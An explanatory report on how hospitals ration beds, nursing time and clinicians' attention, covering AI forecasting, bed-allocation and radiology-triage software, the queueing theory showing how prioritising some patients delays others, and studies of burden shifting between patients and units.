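# AI systems that allocate staff attention, beds and nursing time among patients

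## What do hospitals ration, and which of these decisions do AI systems now make?

Hospitals rarely have enough beds, nurses and doctors to meet every patient's needs at once, so staff ration them, giving them to some patients before others or instead of others. Most of this rationing is routine. A nurse decides who in the waiting room is seen first, a bed manager chooses which of six patients gets a free bed, and a supervisor sends the one spare nurse to the third floor.

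Software now takes part in many of these decisions. Some systems forecast how many patients will arrive, some recommend who should get what, and some make the assignment themselves. *The CARE Framework* (Varghese, 2026) reports that 71% of US hospitals use some predictive AI, but that only 68 of 6,093 run a full AI command centre, a central hub for beds, staff and transfers.

### One patient's route through the hospital

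A hypothetical 78-year-old woman with pneumonia is driven to the emergency department by her daughter on a January evening. She first competes for a place in the queue. A nurse performs triage, sorting patients by urgency to decide whom the staff see first, and where. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index for this, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

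The nurse makes four checks in order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention right now is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous drugs. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Last, the nurse looks at the vital signs and reconsiders the level if they are dangerous. The woman needs blood tests, a chest X-ray and intravenous antibiotics, which points to level 3. But she is breathing 26 times a minute, above the handbook's danger threshold of 20 for adults, so the nurse moves her up to level 2.

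That level describes her acuity, or how urgently ill she is. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales also use the level to set how long a patient can wait for a doctor, but the American scale doesn't. In studies the handbook cites, nurses chose the correct level 59% of the time. Undertriage means ranking a patient as less urgent than her condition warrants, and overtriage means ranking her as more urgent. People over 65 have a higher risk of undertriage.

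Next she needs a doctor's time. Level 2 puts her ahead of patients at levels 3 to 5 but doesn't free a doctor to see her. According to the handbook, some level 2 patients in crowded departments wait when they should not.

When a doctor admits an emergency patient and no ward bed is free, the patient waits in the emergency department, which hospitals call boarding. The usual US safety limit for boarding is four hours. In a study of 56 hospitals published in August 2026, 53.6% of 492,135 patients admitted to general medicine boarded for at least that long, according to HealthDay's *ED Boarding Time Varies Considerably Across Hospitals* (2026). An earlier national study found a rate of a little over 25% in ordinary months and about 35% in winter, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Wait times for emergency hospitalization keep getting higher*.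 The two studies count different patients, because the newer one covers only general medical patients, in hospitals that do not represent the whole country.

She is waiting for a ward team as well as a bed. *Waiting for a bed, but not for care*, the same institute's account of the 56-hospital study, reports that 23% of boarding patients waited four hours or more for a ward team to take over their care. Some hospitals consistently complete this handover in under four hours by sending ward doctors to the emergency department, while others take more than a day. Ward doctors' attention is therefore also scarce, and a hospital can ration it well or badly however many beds are free.

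Hospital wards divide nurses' time among patients, and some places set a minimum share by law, as a nurse-to-patient ratio. California allows a nurse at most five patients on medical-surgical wards and two in intensive care, according to the American Nurses Association's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report*. In June 2026, the state extended mandatory ratios to acute psychiatric hospitals (Watkins and Stone, 2026, *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals*). Oregon's *HB 3294* (2025) limits an emergency nurse to five patients at a time and an average of four over a twelve-hour shift.

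A nurse-to-patient ratio treats every patient on a ward as the same amount of work. Acuity scoring tries to correct that by measuring "acuity" in its second sense, how much nursing care a patient needs. Sicker patients do not always need more of it. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* (Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compared Swedish wards and found that patients on a general medicine and stroke ward needed more basic nursing care than patients on a cardiac intensive care ward, many of whom could walk.

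*Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) describes the Safer Nursing Care Tool, the most common scoring method in England. A nurse puts each patient into one of five levels, from stable to needing support for several organs. Each level has a multiplier, which is the number of full-time nursing posts needed to care for one such patient around the clock, allowing for holidays and sickness. The ward's requirement is the sum of its patients' multipliers. The study found an average of 1.64 posts per patient, so a ward of 20 patients would need about 33 posts. Hospitals can use scoring and ratios together, and California requires them to. There, the ratio is a minimum, and hospitals must add staff above it according to a patient classification system. When a ward runs short during a shift, a manager may send a float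 nurse, who moves between units to cover gaps.

On her second night the woman's breathing worsens. Many hospitals run an early warning system, software that scores inpatients' risk of deteriorating and alerts staff. British hospitals base theirs on the National Early Warning Score, which nurses work out from vital signs. A high score may lead the ward to call a rapid response team, a small group, usually with intensive-care skills, that visits deteriorating patients. If two wards call the same team at once, one of them has to wait. If the team decides that the woman needs intensive care, she then competes with other patients for an intensive-care bed.

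Once she recovers, a physiotherapist has to judge whether she can manage at home, a doctor has to write the discharge summary, and somebody may have to find her a place in a nursing facility. These assessments often start late for patients who boarded for a long time, because ward-based therapists usually do them. Until they are finished, she occupies a bed that another patient may be waiting for downstairs.

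### A score, a capacity and a rule

Each of these decisions has three parts: a score for how urgent, risky or demanding a patient is; the capacity available, in beds, nurses or minutes; and an allocation rule that determines who gets what, based on the score and the capacity.

Suppose five patients could use a monitored bed tonight, and software has estimated, with perfect accuracy, each one's chance of deteriorating by morning. The figures are invented for this example.

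| Patient | Risk without a monitored bed | Risk with one | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| B | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| C | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| D | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| E | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

Using only the first column of risks and the rule "highest risk first", A gets a bed when one is free, A and B get beds when two are free, and A, B and C get beds when three are free. C's score is 20% on all three nights, so whether C gets a bed depends entirely on how many there are. A different rule, "everyone above 15%", selects A, B and C regardless of capacity. On a night with two beds, that rule doesn't determine which of them goes without, so something else has to, perhaps the order of arrival or a persuasive phone call.

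The parts are harder to keep separate in practice than in theory. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that triage nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign urgency levels according to how many beds are free, sometimes because colleagues press them to downgrade a patient. A hospital where this happens loses track of how many urgent patients it keeps waiting. Nursing scores can also be distorted, upward or downward. Meredith and colleagues suspect that some wards overstate how much care patients need to improve their chances of getting staff, while the California Nurses Association (2025), a union, claims that hospitals often adjust their classification systems to fit a budget. Neither source measures how often this happens, but wards and hospitals both have an obvious motive.

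When software applies the rule, its designers usually give it an objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as total waiting time. If they cannot measure what they care about, they use a proxy, a measurable substitute, such as cost for need. Because capacity is limited, improving things for one patient, unit or institution can mean delay, extra work or added risk for another, which is called burden shifting.

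### From forecast to automatic action

The most cautious AI systems only forecast demand, and staff decide how to adjust shifts and beds. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a tool that predicts emergency admissions three weeks ahead and warns hospitals of surges, using data such as past admissions, the day of the week and temperature forecasts. By December 2025, 50 NHS organisations were using it, with 170 active users a month, according to the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks*. That is three or four people per organisation, which is consistent with a tool for planners. The government credits the tool with faster treatment, but its announcement quotes managers who praise it and gives no data on waiting times.

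Some software recommends an allocation, but a person makes the decision. *AI Bed Management Software* (Suri, 2026), a vendor's guide, describes products that track every bed, predict when each will come free and rank the options for staff placing an incoming patient. *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a 14-week NHS project that tried this idea but produced only a proof of concept.

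Some software makes the assignment itself. Kontakt.io, a company that tracks people and equipment inside hospitals, sells a product that assigns exam rooms as patients arrive and staff become free. Several US hospitals have begun piloting it, according to Hospital Management's *Kontakt introduces AI agent*. Nurse scheduling has also shifted toward automatic assignment, with systems such as HCA's Timpani. Staff may want to override these systems, which means departing from what the system recommends or assigns. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse, a composite based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week trying and failing to find anyone able to override the scheduler.

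Strictly defined, an agent is an AI system that takes steps towards a goal, such as assigning a bed or calling in a nurse, rather than only outputting a score. Vendors in 2026 use the word much more loosely. In November Scale AI's *Introducing Scale for Hospital Operations* (2026) announced five hospital "agents". By the company's description, one recommends tests and prescriptions for a clinician to review, one drafts reports for a clinician to sign, one summarises records and one ranks safety incidents for investigators, so these four only advise staff. The fifth sorts referrals by urgency, matches them to appointment slots and can rework existing schedules to fit in urgent patients. The announcement mentions clinician review for the tests, prescriptions and draft reports but not for the schedule changes, so the fifth agent may well make those on its own.

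Vendors also claim a larger role for AI on the wards. Rakshan (2026), writing for the vendor Acuvate in *From Empty Beds to Intelligent Spaces*, promises bed-allocation agents that carry out decisions within set limits without waiting for a person to start them. According to HospiMedica's *AI Tool Promises to Reduce Length of Hospital Stays* (2026), Kontakt.io says that a second product of its own predicts bottlenecks and coordinates the next steps towards discharge. Both accounts are sales descriptions. Philips is more tentative about bedside care. Its *The promise of AI agents in acute care* presents a future scenario in which an agent notices that a patient's oxygen probe has slipped, asks her to adjust it, and calls the nurse only if the reading stays low.

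Software that acts alone seems mostly to assign rooms, appointment slots and shifts, while staff still formally make the decisions about a patient's treatment. This division protects patients less than one might hope, because scheduling also affects their care. Fitting in an urgent patient moves someone else's appointment, and a shift roster determines how much nursing time a whole ward gets. Even an advisory alert takes some of a nurse's attention if she dismisses it.

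### How accurate scores can produce poor allocations

The last column of the table lets us compare two ways of assigning two beds. "Highest risk first" gives them to A and B and prevents, on average, 22 deteriorations per hundred such nights. Giving them to B and C prevents 30. The risk estimates are perfect in both cases, but the first rule does worse because the software scored only risk, and A, though in the most danger, gains little from a monitored bed. The arithmetic does not settle the ethical question of whether a hospital should pass over its sickest patient to prevent eight more deteriorations per hundred nights.

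Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, states the general problem as choosing allocations so as to

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[u(p_i, r_j)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_{ij} \le C_j$$

Here π is 1 if patient *i* gets resource *j* and 0 otherwise, *u* is the health gain from getting it compared with going without, and *C* is the number available. Ferzana then simulated 500 patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and compared two rules that used the same risk model. One rule gave resources to patients above a risk threshold until the resources ran out. The other chose the patients with the largest expected gain and produced 18–25% more total benefit. Its advantage grew as resources became scarcer, as it does in the table. With three beds the two rules tie, but with one bed the threshold rule prevents 4 deteriorations per hundred nights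 and the expected-gain rule prevents 18.

The percentage deserves little weight. The patients are synthetic, and the simulation scored the rules by nearly the same quantity that the winning rule maximises, so that rule was almost certain to win. The logical point still holds, because one example is enough to prove it.

A patient's score also contains no information about other patients. An early warning system could correctly flag ten patients in the same hour, and a hospital with one rapid response team would still have to decide the order in which to see them.

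Meredith and colleagues built a model that estimates nursing workload from routine records, to spare nurses from scoring every patient by hand. In a test on 11,592 ward assessments from one English hospital, its estimates were off by 4.9% on average. But it tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, and it underestimated most on the surgical high-care unit and the renal transplant unit. A manager who sent float nurses wherever the model showed the greatest need would tend to leave those two units short.

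## Why does moving one patient up a queue delay the others?

A doctor can attend to only one patient at a time. When software moves a patient forward in a queue, everyone that patient passes waits a little longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much longer and for whom.

The clearest calculations of this delay come from radiology, where radiologists read scans from a list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 "AI-triage devices", according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). These programs check each new scan for signs of one dangerous condition and move suspicious scans to the top of the list. The same mathematics applies to other queues, including an emergency department's waiting room.

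### How long one radiologist's queue gets

FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues modelled a reading list with one such device in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). The arrival rate, λ, is the number of scans that arrive per hour. The service time is how long a radiologist takes to read one scan, and the service rate, μ, is how many scans the radiologist could read in an hour without a break. With one radiologist, λ divided by μ gives the traffic intensity, ρ, the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. Without a device, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, or "first-in, first-out".

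Suppose one radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan on average, and 1.6 scans arrive per hour. The radiologist could read two an hour, so the traffic intensity is 0.8. The average scan waits two hours, even though the radiologist is free for a fifth of the day.

The wait is long because scans arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to read. Three scans may arrive within ten minutes. This example assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. A radiologist who has nothing to read at noon cannot save that time for a rush at one o'clock.

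The two hours can be worked out in a few steps. A new scan finds the radiologist busy 80% of the time. With exponential reading times, the reading in progress then has another 30 minutes to go on average, however long it has already taken. So the new scan waits an average of 24 minutes (0.8 × 30) for the current reading to end. It also waits for the scans ahead of it in the queue. If the average wait is *W* hours, there are 1.6*W* scans in the queue on average, and reading them takes 0.8*W* hours. In minutes, then, W = 24 + 0.8W, which gives W = 120. *Queues with Small Advice* (2020) sets out the general relationship behind this result:

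$$W = \frac{V}{1-\rho}, \qquad V = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{2}$$

*V* is the average time left on the reading in progress, here 24 minutes, and *S* is the service time. The divisor makes waits rise steeply as a department fills up. At a traffic intensity of 0.5 the average wait is 30 minutes, and at 0.9 it is four and a half hours.

### Moving some scans to the front

Now suppose software flags some of the scans, and the radiologist reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one. The two groups are called priority classes. The radiologist still finishes the current scan before starting a newly flagged one. Suppose also that the software flags scans at random, which isolates the effect of reordering.

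A flagged scan waits for the current reading and for any flagged scans ahead of it. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it, and also for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it. Formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues use give these average waits, in minutes:

| Share of scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Average for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 120 | 120 |
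| 5% | 25 | 125 | 120 |
| 20% | 29 | 143 | 120 |
| 50% | 40 | 200 | 120 |
| 80% | 67 | 333 | 120 |
| All | 120 | – | 120 |

When the software flags 20% of scans, each flagged patient waits about 91 minutes less and each of the others waits about 23 minutes more. The others outnumber the flagged patients four to one, so the gains and losses cancel out. When it flags half of the scans, each flagged patient saves less time than at 20%, and each of the others waits longer.

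Some radiologists may instead stop what they are reading whenever a flagged scan arrives. If 20% of scans are flagged, those scans then wait about 6 minutes and the others about 149, counting the time that interrupted scans spend half-read. The average wait is still 120 minutes.

### The conservation law

The average stays at 120 because of a general theorem. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that for a large class of ordering rules

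$$\sum_p \rho_p W_p = \text{constant}$$

where ρ*p* is the share of the server's time that group *p* takes up and *Wp* is that group's average wait.

*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) proves in a few lines that when a single server handles a queue, the order doesn't affect the total of all the waits, each multiplied by that job's own service time. Suppose a radiologist reads scan A and then scan B. If the two are swapped, A waits longer by B's reading time, and B waits less by A's reading time. When each wait is multiplied by the scan's own reading time, A's product rises by the two reading times multiplied together, and B's falls by the same amount, so the total does not change. Repeated swaps can turn one order into any other, so the total is the same for every order.

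The law fixes the total wait when each wait is weighted by the work that patient needs, but the plain average can still change. Suppose a 10-minute scan and a 50-minute scan arrive together. The total wait is 10 minutes if the radiologist reads the short one first and 50 minutes if the long one goes first. Multiplying each wait by that scan's reading time gives a total of 500 in either order. A department can therefore improve its average wait by reading quick scans first, whether or not those patients need it most. The plain average stays fixed only when every group has the same average reading time, as in the table.

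The law requires that the server never sits idle while someone waits, and that the order of service does not affect when people arrive or how long each person takes to serve. In its standard form, it also requires that the server never interrupts a job, and *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) adds that the ordering rule must not use information about how much work remains. Under these conditions, the possible pairs of average waits for two groups form a straight line, with strict priority for one group at each end. Changing the schedule can move the averages along that line, but it cannot make both groups wait less.

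*An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* (Schrage, 1970) extended the law to a wider range of single-server queues. The law can fail when there are several servers. In Dijkstra's counterexample, three customers arrive together at two servers and need one, one and two units of time. Starting with the two short jobs gives a weighted total of 2, while starting with one short job and the long job gives 1. *Multi-Channel Cognitive Radio Networks* (2014) describes an earlier multi-server version that holds only if both groups have the same service times.

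The law is only approximate in most hospitals, because they have several doctors, who may work faster when the waiting room fills up, and because patients who wait too long can get sicker and need more care. It is still sensible to start by assuming that reordering a queue moves waiting from some patients to others, unless someone can identify which of the law's conditions fails.

### What a missed urgent case loses

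Real devices flag urgent cases more often than other cases, but they also miss some. A device's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that it flags. Thompson and colleagues calculate the average wait of patients with the condition as

$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \text{sensitivity} \times W_{\text{flagged}} + (1-\text{sensitivity}) \times W_{\text{unflagged}}$$

If a device flags 20% of all scans and has a sensitivity of 90%, the average urgent patient in the example waits 40 minutes instead of 120. But the one in ten whom it misses waits 143 minutes, 23 minutes longer than with no device. With a lower threshold for a flag, the device misses fewer urgent patients, but those it misses wait longer. If it flags half of the scans, a missed patient waits 200 minutes.

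*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a German university hospital's reading list. Urgent X-rays that the AI missed went to the end of the list and waited dangerously long. Average reporting times for critical findings still fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50, according to *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, a 2024 review. A hospital that checked only the average would see a success and miss these delays.

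One remedy is to let every patient's priority grow with time, so that a missed case eventually reaches the front. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (2020) analyses such a queue as the rate at which patients arrive approaches the rate at which they can be treated. A group that gains priority three times as fast as another waits a third as long, but every group's wait grows without limit, including that of the most urgent. Fixed priorities protect the most urgent group better under such a load, so the remedy lengthens urgent patients' waits most when the hospital is busiest.

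### Several devices and one radiologist

Radiology departments have begun to use several devices at once, each for a different condition. Mastrianni and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, built a model of this called multi-QuCAD. It simulates patients who arrive at random and gives each one a type of scan, a condition or none, and a result from any device that checks that type of scan. It then puts the same patients through two reading lists, one in order of arrival and one with flagged scans first, and compares each patient's two waits. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 patients and checked the results against formulas.

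Their main experiments involve three brain emergencies. One is a large-vessel stroke, in which a clot blocks one of the brain's main arteries. Radiologists usually diagnose it from a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. The other two are subdural and subarachnoid bleeds, which occur around the brain and show up on a plain CT scan. Based on published studies, the researchers assumed that 12.5% of angiograms show a large-vessel stroke, 21% of plain scans show a subdural bleed and 5.3% of plain scans show a subarachnoid bleed. They found no data on the mix of scans, so they assumed 30% angiograms and 70% plain scans. One radiologist reads every scan, taking an average of 30 minutes each.

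The devices' accuracy figures are averages of the published results for 12 FDA-cleared stroke products and 12 for bleeds. The stroke device flags 92% of patients who have a stroke (its sensitivity) and leaves 91% of patients without one unflagged (its specificity). For bleeds, the figures are 94% and 93%.

The first experiment used only the stroke device and left out subarachnoid bleeds. Stroke patients waited less and subdural patients waited longer, but the time saved per stroke patient was always greater than the time added per subdural patient. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, the study's inputs and the formulas behind the table give an average saving of about 87 minutes for a stroke patient and an added wait of about 6 minutes for a subdural patient. The added wait is small because the device flags only about 6% of all scans, so the delay is spread over many people.

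This balance changed when the researchers lowered the stroke device's threshold, which produced more false positives. Stroke patients gained the most when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of angiograms without a stroke. At that point, subdural patients waited up to about 15 minutes longer than with no device. Beyond it, so many false alarms moved to the front of the queue that they delayed patients with real strokes too, and the delay for subdural patients grew to about 50 minutes.

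The second experiment added a device for subdural bleeds. Subdural patients now gained as well, and stroke patients lost little of their advantage.

In the third experiment, the researchers added patients with subarachnoid bleeds but no device to find them. These patients waited significantly longer, while the other two groups kept nearly all of their time savings. The same formulas give the patients with subarachnoid bleeds an extra wait of about 20 minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.8, or 24 minutes if flagged scans interrupt the radiologist. Patients in the other two groups save more than 80 minutes each.

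For this experiment the researchers ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones, yet the less urgent patients went first because a device existed to flag their condition. Ranking the flagged scans by urgency made almost no difference to subarachnoid patients, since most of them had no flag. A less accurate subdural device helped them because it wrongly flagged more plain scans, including some that showed subarachnoid bleeds. With enough of these errors, subarachnoid patients were seen sooner than they would have been without the device, while subdural patients waited longer than they would have with a more accurate one.

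The example is somewhat artificial, because the bleed device's accuracy figures come from 12 real products that target any bleeding inside the skull and may well detect many subarachnoid bleeds. But the same problem would arise with any urgent condition that no device covers.

Nobody has yet checked the several-device model against a real hospital. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) checked the one-device model in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, using 11,252 chest scans from a US academic hospital before and after it introduced a device that flags blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 69 to 47 minutes. On nights and weekends it fell from 45 to 42 minutes, which could easily be chance. The model had predicted savings of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes on nights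 and weekends.

That agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' use of the model's predictions for three radiologists. The hospital's records did not show how many were available. Radiologists there put the usual number at three or four, and with four the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. The study does support the model's broader prediction that priority matters much more in a busy department than in a quiet one.

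The study reports times only for patients who had clots, so it does not measure how much longer the device made everyone else wait. The added wait was probably tiny, because clots appeared in only 0.3% of the scans on those radiologists' lists, and by the study's estimates the device would flag about one scan in 200. If the conservation law holds even roughly, the other patients each waited a few seconds longer on average. One narrow device therefore does little harm to other patients, but the delay grows as a department installs more of them or loosens their thresholds.

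In May 2026 the FDA added multi-QuCAD to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. Developers can now use an official tool to estimate how long their product would delay patients with other conditions.

### When priority does more good than harm

The same total waiting time can do more or less harm, depending on who waits. In the example with 20% flagged, the flagged patients wait fewer minutes in total, and the others wait that many more. Moving the flagged patients forward therefore reduces overall harm if and only if a minute's delay harms them more than it harms the others.

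Treating strokes sooner makes a large difference. Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials in which 3.9% of stroke patients ended up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that doctors treated them. By comparison, six extra minutes of waiting does almost no harm to a patient with a healthy brain scan. But reading a scan sooner helps only if treatment also starts sooner. Multi-QuCAD also measures minutes, not harm, so its results can't show whether the gain for stroke patients outweighs the loss for patients with subarachnoid hemorrhages.

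A scheduler can minimise total harm by following the c-mu rule, which is to serve the patient with the highest *c* × μ first, where *c* is the harm from delaying that patient by one minute and μ is the service rate. Suppose each minute of delay does 10 units of harm to patient A and only 4 to patient B, but A's scan takes 30 minutes to read and B's takes 5. B goes first because B's product is higher (4/5 = 0.8 against 10/30 = 0.33). A then waits 5 minutes and suffers 50 units of harm, whereas if A went first, B would wait 30 minutes and suffer 120. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) credits Smith, and Cox and Smith, with first observing that this rule is exactly optimal. That result assumes that every minute of a patient's wait does the same harm.

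The tenth hour of waiting is often worse than the first. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) considers a case where each minute of waiting does steadily more harm the longer someone has waited, equally for everyone, and all jobs take the same time on average. In that case, first-come, first-served is the best possible rule. Flagging patients at random would leave the average wait at 120 minutes but do more harm, because some people would wait a very long time.

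The rule also has to allow for the software's mistakes. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts it by giving each predicted group an average harm from delay that reflects how often the software misclassifies cases. If a twentieth of the "non-urgent" group are really urgent, the average includes the harm of delaying them, so the group moves up the queue sooner than its label would suggest. To use this method, a hospital needs to know its software's error rates and estimate the harm of delay for each condition as a number, which is much harder.

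Breast screening is a promising place to prioritize patients because most women screened do not have cancer. MedImaging's *AI Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same Day Breast Cancer Workup* describes a study in which an AI model called Mirai rated 12.7% of more than 4,100 mammograms as high risk. The women with high-risk ratings got their results immediately and, if a finding looked suspicious, had further imaging the same day. Among women who turned out to have cancer, the average time to a biopsy fell from more than two months to under ten days. Other women may have waited longer as a result, unless the same-day appointments would otherwise have gone unused.

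### How AI can shorten everyone's wait

AI can reduce waiting for everyone if it reduces the amount of work or increases the capacity to do it. In the worked example, cutting the average reading from 30 minutes to 27 lowers the average wait from 120 minutes to about 69, without reordering the queue. Preventing a tenth of the scans instead, say by identifying patients who do not need one, lowers the wait to about 77 minutes. These small changes have large effects because the radiologist is already so busy.

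Software can also put idle capacity to use. If two hospitals each have one radiologist and the same two-hour average wait, one radiologist will sometimes have nothing to read while scans pile up at the other hospital. Software that merged the two lists and sent each scan to whoever was free first would cut the average wait to about 53 minutes with no extra staff. Pointing out an empty bed that nobody has noticed helps for the same reason. These gains won't last if the hospitals respond by cutting staff or ordering more scans until their radiologists are as busy as before.

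Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, report a case from Singapore in which waits fell for every group of X-rays, which reordering alone could not have achieved. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. At least four weeks later they read the same X-rays again, with AI ordering the list and drafting the reports. The median time to read an X-ray and finish the report fell by 73%, from two minutes to about half a minute. The median time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical X-rays, and from 672 to 64 for normal ones.

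The size of the improvement is less certain. When radiologists work straight through a fixed batch, waits should shrink roughly in proportion to reading time, but the overall time fell by 92%. The two sessions may have differed in other ways, since the first was part of the department's routine work and the second used a saved set of X-rays. The study also introduced the reordering and the drafted reports together, which makes their effects impossible to separate. The best evidence that the AI shortened the work comes from the normal X-rays. They had the lowest priority, so only faster reading could have reduced their times so much.

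## What evidence is there that care for one patient or unit burdens others?

Queueing theory shows that helping one patient can delay another. Researchers have searched hospital records for patients who fared worse when someone else needed care, to find out how often this happens and whether it does harm. Most of these studies involve no AI. They provide fairly good evidence that a bed shortage in one unit causes problems in others, but weaker evidence that an emergency on a ward harms nearby patients.

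### Neighbours on the same ward

When a patient's heart stops, doctors and nurses leave other patients to help. University of Chicago researchers studied what happened to those other patients, using nearly 84,000 admissions to 13 wards of about 20 beds each. In the six hours after one patient had a crisis, the odds that another patient on the ward would have one rose by about 18%, according to UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect*. After two crises, the odds rose by 53%. The other patients also tended to go home later.

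The absolute risk is small. After one crisis, the adjusted increase was 0.6 additional crises per thousand patients over the next six hours. On a full 20-bed ward, that is about one extra crisis for every 90 initial crises. Adjusting for other risk factors cut the increase by more than half, so unmeasured factors may explain some of the remainder.

Diverted attention is the obvious explanation, but greater caution among staff could produce the same result. About 96% of the crises counted as outcomes were transfers to intensive care, which depend on staff decisions as well as on how ill the patient is. After one patient's crisis, staff may watch the others more closely and catch problems they would have missed, or transfer borderline patients as a precaution. Either response would increase transfers without anyone getting sicker.

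If staff were moving borderline patients, the patients they transferred should have been less sick than usual. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that they were as sick as usual, which counts against that explanation. It also reports no difference in overall mortality. Diverted attention should do the most harm at night, when fewer staff are present. UChicago Medicine's account of the study describes the risk as slightly higher at night, while The Hospitalist describes the night-time increase as not statistically significant. Both could be right, because a larger estimate based on fewer events can still be due to chance.

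A later study covered 118,529 stays on general medicine wards in five Toronto hospitals, counting a death or a transfer to intensive care as a crisis. After one crisis, the adjusted odds of another on the same ward within six hours were 39% higher. Almost all of the increase came from transfers, whose odds rose by 67%. The odds of death rose by 8%, which could easily be chance, and after two or more crises they were, if anything, lower than usual. The data do not rule out a rise in deaths of up to 19% after one crisis, but they give little support to the idea that patients die because a crisis nearby takes staff away from them.

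The Toronto researchers also used a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. A crisis on one ward did not predict crises on similar wards in the same hospital. This makes hospital-wide causes less likely, such as a bad week for flu or a newly free intensive-care bed, which patients on any ward could use. It does not help to show whether staff were distracted or more watchful, because either effect would occur on the ward where the crisis happened.

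Interviews with hospital staff suggest another reason for the extra transfers. In *Hospital nurses and physicians' experiences practicing patient safety work*, ward nurses and rapid response staff described nurses who called the rapid response team to ease their own workload and almost begged it to take a patient away. An emergency that occupies half of a ward's nurses gives the rest more reason to make such calls. The burden then falls on the intensive-care unit and the next patient who needs a bed there.

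Researchers found the opposite pattern in 13,628 admissions to a children's intensive-care unit in Chicago. A child's odds of a crisis were 18% lower in the six hours after another child had one. A crisis meant starting a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation, a cardiac arrest, or death; transfers did not count. The researchers suggest that staff became more vigilant, and that a unit with more nurses per patient copes better with an emergency. A busy team may also have put off starting some ventilators, which would lower the count without helping anyone.

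*The unexpected costs of expertise* reports that when a high-risk baby arrived unexpectedly in a newborn intensive care unit, the babies already there received more intensive treatment but their health hardly improved. When a unit is crowded, the hospital has more need to call in highly specialised doctors, who then take over the care of some of the other babies and treat them more aggressively. So one patient's emergency can lead to extra care of little value for other patients, as well as to neglect.

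### What staff leave behind when they answer a call

Members of the medical emergency team (the Australian term for a rapid response team) at a Sydney hospital leave other duties to attend calls. To study this diversion directly, the Concord Medical Emergency Team Incidents Study Investigators (2014), in *Incidents resulting from staff leaving normal duties to attend medical emergency team calls*, surveyed staff who had attended 332 calls over 18 weeks. A call drew eight people on average, typically for 20 minutes each.

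Staff reported 378 incidents, or 1.1 per call, mostly interruptions to normal duties, ward rounds and patient reviews. In the two most serious incidents, one patient wandered off the ward and another fell without injury while their nurses were away. Nobody reported a death, a disability or a longer stay. The survey missed a third of the attendances. If staff at those attendances had problems at the same rate, the true figure is about 1.7 incidents per call.

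This result is compatible with the Chicago study, although it looks more reassuring. At one extra crisis for every 90 emergencies, 332 calls would cause about four, and the survey would have captured them only if staff noticed each one and connected it with the call. The survey also found that staff had entered only three of the 378 incidents in the hospital's reporting systems.

### Full intensive-care units and the wrong wards

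The evidence about beds is stronger, partly because hospitals record where every patient is. *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2012) found that a cardiac unit tended to discharge patients early when it was full, and that those patients were more likely to need readmission to the unit later.

Whether early discharge frees capacity depends on how often patients come back and how long they then stay. Suppose that discharging a patient a day early saves one bed-day, and that a readmission uses five. If early discharge raised the chance of readmission by 20 percentage points, the extra readmissions would use one bed-day on average and cancel the saving, so the unit gains only if the increase is smaller than that. Kc and Terwiesch found a net gain from discharging less severely ill patients early. Among the most severely ill, readmissions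 rose when the unit was short of beds, which reduced its effective capacity when demand was highest.

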